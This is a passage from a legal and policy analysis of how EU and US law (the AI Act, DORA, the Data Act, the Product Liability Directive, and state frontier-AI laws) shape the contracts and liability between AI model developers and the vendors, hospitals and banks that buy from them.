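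The written-agreement rule contains no such exception. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses under it too, unless their marketing or other conduct shows that they accepted those uses. On that view, OpenAI's statement that its services aren't intended for diagnosis might not help it much if it sold a health-care product to a vendor it knew was building a diagnostic tool. Schnurr worries that suppliers facing vague demands will withhold useful models from medicine. The concern is reasonable, but the think tank that published the paper received support for the project from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties.

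Long supply chains create a bigger gap. The text refers to an agreement between the vendor and each supplier, but a vendor can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about. Schnurr would have each company get information from its direct supplier and pass it on, but concedes that the Act is "largely silent on these upstream flows". A vendor that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock has a contract with Anthropic and could ask it for the information directly. A vendor that uses a Llama model there buys from Amazon, which would have to get the information from Meta.

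The rule also doesn't specify what the developer owes the vendor for breaking the agreement, so the usual liability cap could still apply. The deterrent is a public fine, none of which the vendor would receive. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this fine for breaches of these cooperation duties. The European Union's *Article 99 Penalties* sets the maximum for these breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with Anthropic's latest annualized revenue of $68 billion, 3% is about $2 billion, or 1,000 times the hospital group's $2 million cap.

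### The postponement

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay also covers Article 25.

The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the postponement of the rules to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also explains an exemption for systems already on the market. A vendor that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same type of system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, but the vendor has an incentive to argue that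 it doesn't. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A vendor negotiating today can still point to the coming rules and ask for a clause that takes effect when they do.

### What developers must already disclose

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties towards the companies that build on them. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to provide enough information for a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations. The European Union's *Annex XII* sets the minimum information they must provide, but this minimum is of limited use for safety.

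| Information | Whom the developer must give it to |
| --- | --- |
| Intended tasks, usage policy and licence | Companies that build on the model |
| Architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats | Companies that build on the model |
| Type and origin of the data for training and testing | Companies that build on the model |
| Results of the developer's evaluations | Authorities, on request |
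| Serious incidents, for the most advanced models | Authorities |

The minimum list doesn't include test results, though a vendor could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without them. Trade secrets also give the developer grounds to withhold the results.

If a developer breaks these rules, the vendor can complain to the European Commission instead of suing. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has been open to vendors since July 2026. The vendor can also complain that the developer of an advanced model has failed to assess and reduce systemic risks, even though no contract promised this. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the model rules.

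This makes enforcement much cheaper for a small vendor, because the Commission investigates. But the vendor has to identify itself and supply enough evidence for an assessment, and it receives no compensation. Only companies that build AI systems can complain, so a hospital that uses the vendor's finished product would have to persuade the vendor to do so.

### Contracts that every European bank must have

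The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, dictates terms for the contracts under which banks, insurers and other financial firms buy technology services. If a service supports an important part of the business, the contract must include precise performance targets, rights for the firm and its regulator to inspect the supplier, and a transition period so that the firm can leave safely. Access to an AI model will probably count as such a service if, for example, a bank uses it to approve loans.

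This strengthens buyers more than any other law discussed here. US banks can ask for similar terms, but a supplier may refuse. In the EU, a developer that refuses can't lawfully supply any bank with an important service of this kind. Because the law requires every bank to demand the same terms, the banks don't need to agree on a boycott, which would carry antitrust risk.

DORA was written mainly with outages and cyberattacks in mind. A bank could use the performance targets to set a maximum error rate for a model, but nothing forces it to choose one that protects loan applicants. The bank might care much more about how quickly the service recovers from a crash.

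### Unfair terms under the Data Act

Another EU law, the Data Act, has applied since September 2025. If one business imposes an unfair term about data on another, the term doesn't bind the second business. A clause that excludes liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing is unfair, for example. This protects a buyer only if it tried to negotiate the term and couldn't influence it, so the buyer should keep a record of the attempt.

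Suppose a developer loses a hospital group's patient data through gross negligence and relies on a clause that caps its liability at one year's fees. The group could argue that the cap is not binding under the Data Act. The Act probably wouldn't help if the model recommended a wrong dose, because the cap would then limit liability for a bad answer, which has nothing to do with access to data. So the Act gives buyers some leverage over data but doesn't affect the caps that matter most for safety.

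The EU Data Act also makes it cheaper to change suppliers, because from 12 January 2027 suppliers of cloud and similar services may no longer charge customers for switching. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports in *EU Data Act* (2025) that the Commission has drafted optional contract terms for data sharing and standard clauses for cloud contracts. A hospital group that moves to another model would still have to pay to test it, which may well cost more than the transfer.

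### State laws that put safety policies on the record

US state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

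SB 53 partly makes up for the absence of developers' safety policies from standard contracts. If a developer skips a test that its published framework requires, it breaks the law. If the developer is Anthropic, it may also break its contractual promise to obey the law, though its liability cap would still apply.

But these frameworks concern catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, and contain little about dosage errors. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 gives the hospital group some useful facts about the developer but little other help with its ordinary problems. It comes closer to replacing the contract for harm to strangers, because the state can enforce it without having suffered a loss. It also covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which customers' contracts don't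 cover.

The incident reports go to the state rather than to customers, so a hospital group that wants prompt notice still needs its own contract clause. The fines are also small. If the tests cost $2 million, a developer that risks a single $1 million fine would save money by skipping them, though bad publicity and repeated fines could wipe out the savings.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Developers can't cancel these audits as they could a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator. To use an audit in a dispute, a hospital group would need to see the findings and know which model version they cover, so it should ask for both in its contract.

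### A claim that needs no contract

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to making the buyer's contract unnecessary. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the maker of the finished product or the maker of a defective component, without proving that anyone was careless. Neither maker can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

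If a patient in Germany receives the wrong dose because of a defective AI summary, the patient could claim against the vendor and perhaps against the model's developer, although neither dealt with the patient. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. This is much like a contract clause that counts a missing test log against the developer.

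The hospital group gets no claim of its own, because the directive compensates only natural persons. If its staff spend 1,000 hours correcting records, it still has to rely on its contract.

The directive should also make vendors demand more from developers. If it raises the chance that a vendor must pay for a $1 million injury from 30% to 60%, the vendor's expected loss rises from $300,000 to $600,000. It then becomes worth spending $500,000 to obtain and enforce a testing promise that prevents the injury.

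The directive stops developers from limiting their liability to the patient, but it does not generally stop businesses from agreeing between themselves who pays in the end. If the patient won $1 million from OpenAI, for example, OpenAI could try to recover the money from the vendor under its customer indemnity. The patient would still be paid, but OpenAI would have much less reason to improve the model unless the vendor couldn't afford to reimburse it.

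### Whether AI needs its own floor

McCoy and Wachter's argument applies to AI fairly well. Suppose a developer has 500 customers that each pay $2 million a year, and a safeguard costs it $50 million a year, or $100,000 per customer. A rival without the safeguard can charge 5% less, and customers can't easily see the difference in safety. If the rival's model then causes a disaster, customers may lose confidence in the careful developer too. A law requiring both companies to have the safeguard would remove the rival's price advantage and protect third parties as well as customers.

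A legal minimum for AI would also be easier to police than one for mortgages in one respect, because there would be fewer firms to monitor. Three developers account for most AI deployments, whereas more than 3,000 firms paid repurchase claims to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Choosing what to require is harder. Lenders already knew how to verify an income when regulators made it compulsory, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model is safe. A detailed rule written now could oblige developers to run outdated tests for years, and they could deflect customers' requests for better ones by saying they already comply with the law. A safer law would require developers to keep complete test records, report incidents and admit independent auditors, but leave buyers to negotiate the tests for their own uses. A hospital, for example, needs a limit on dosage errors that would be useless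 to a bank.

Even a well-designed legal minimum would have gaps. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to inform the companies that build on those models, unless a model poses systemic risk, and those companies often have no contract to rely on either.
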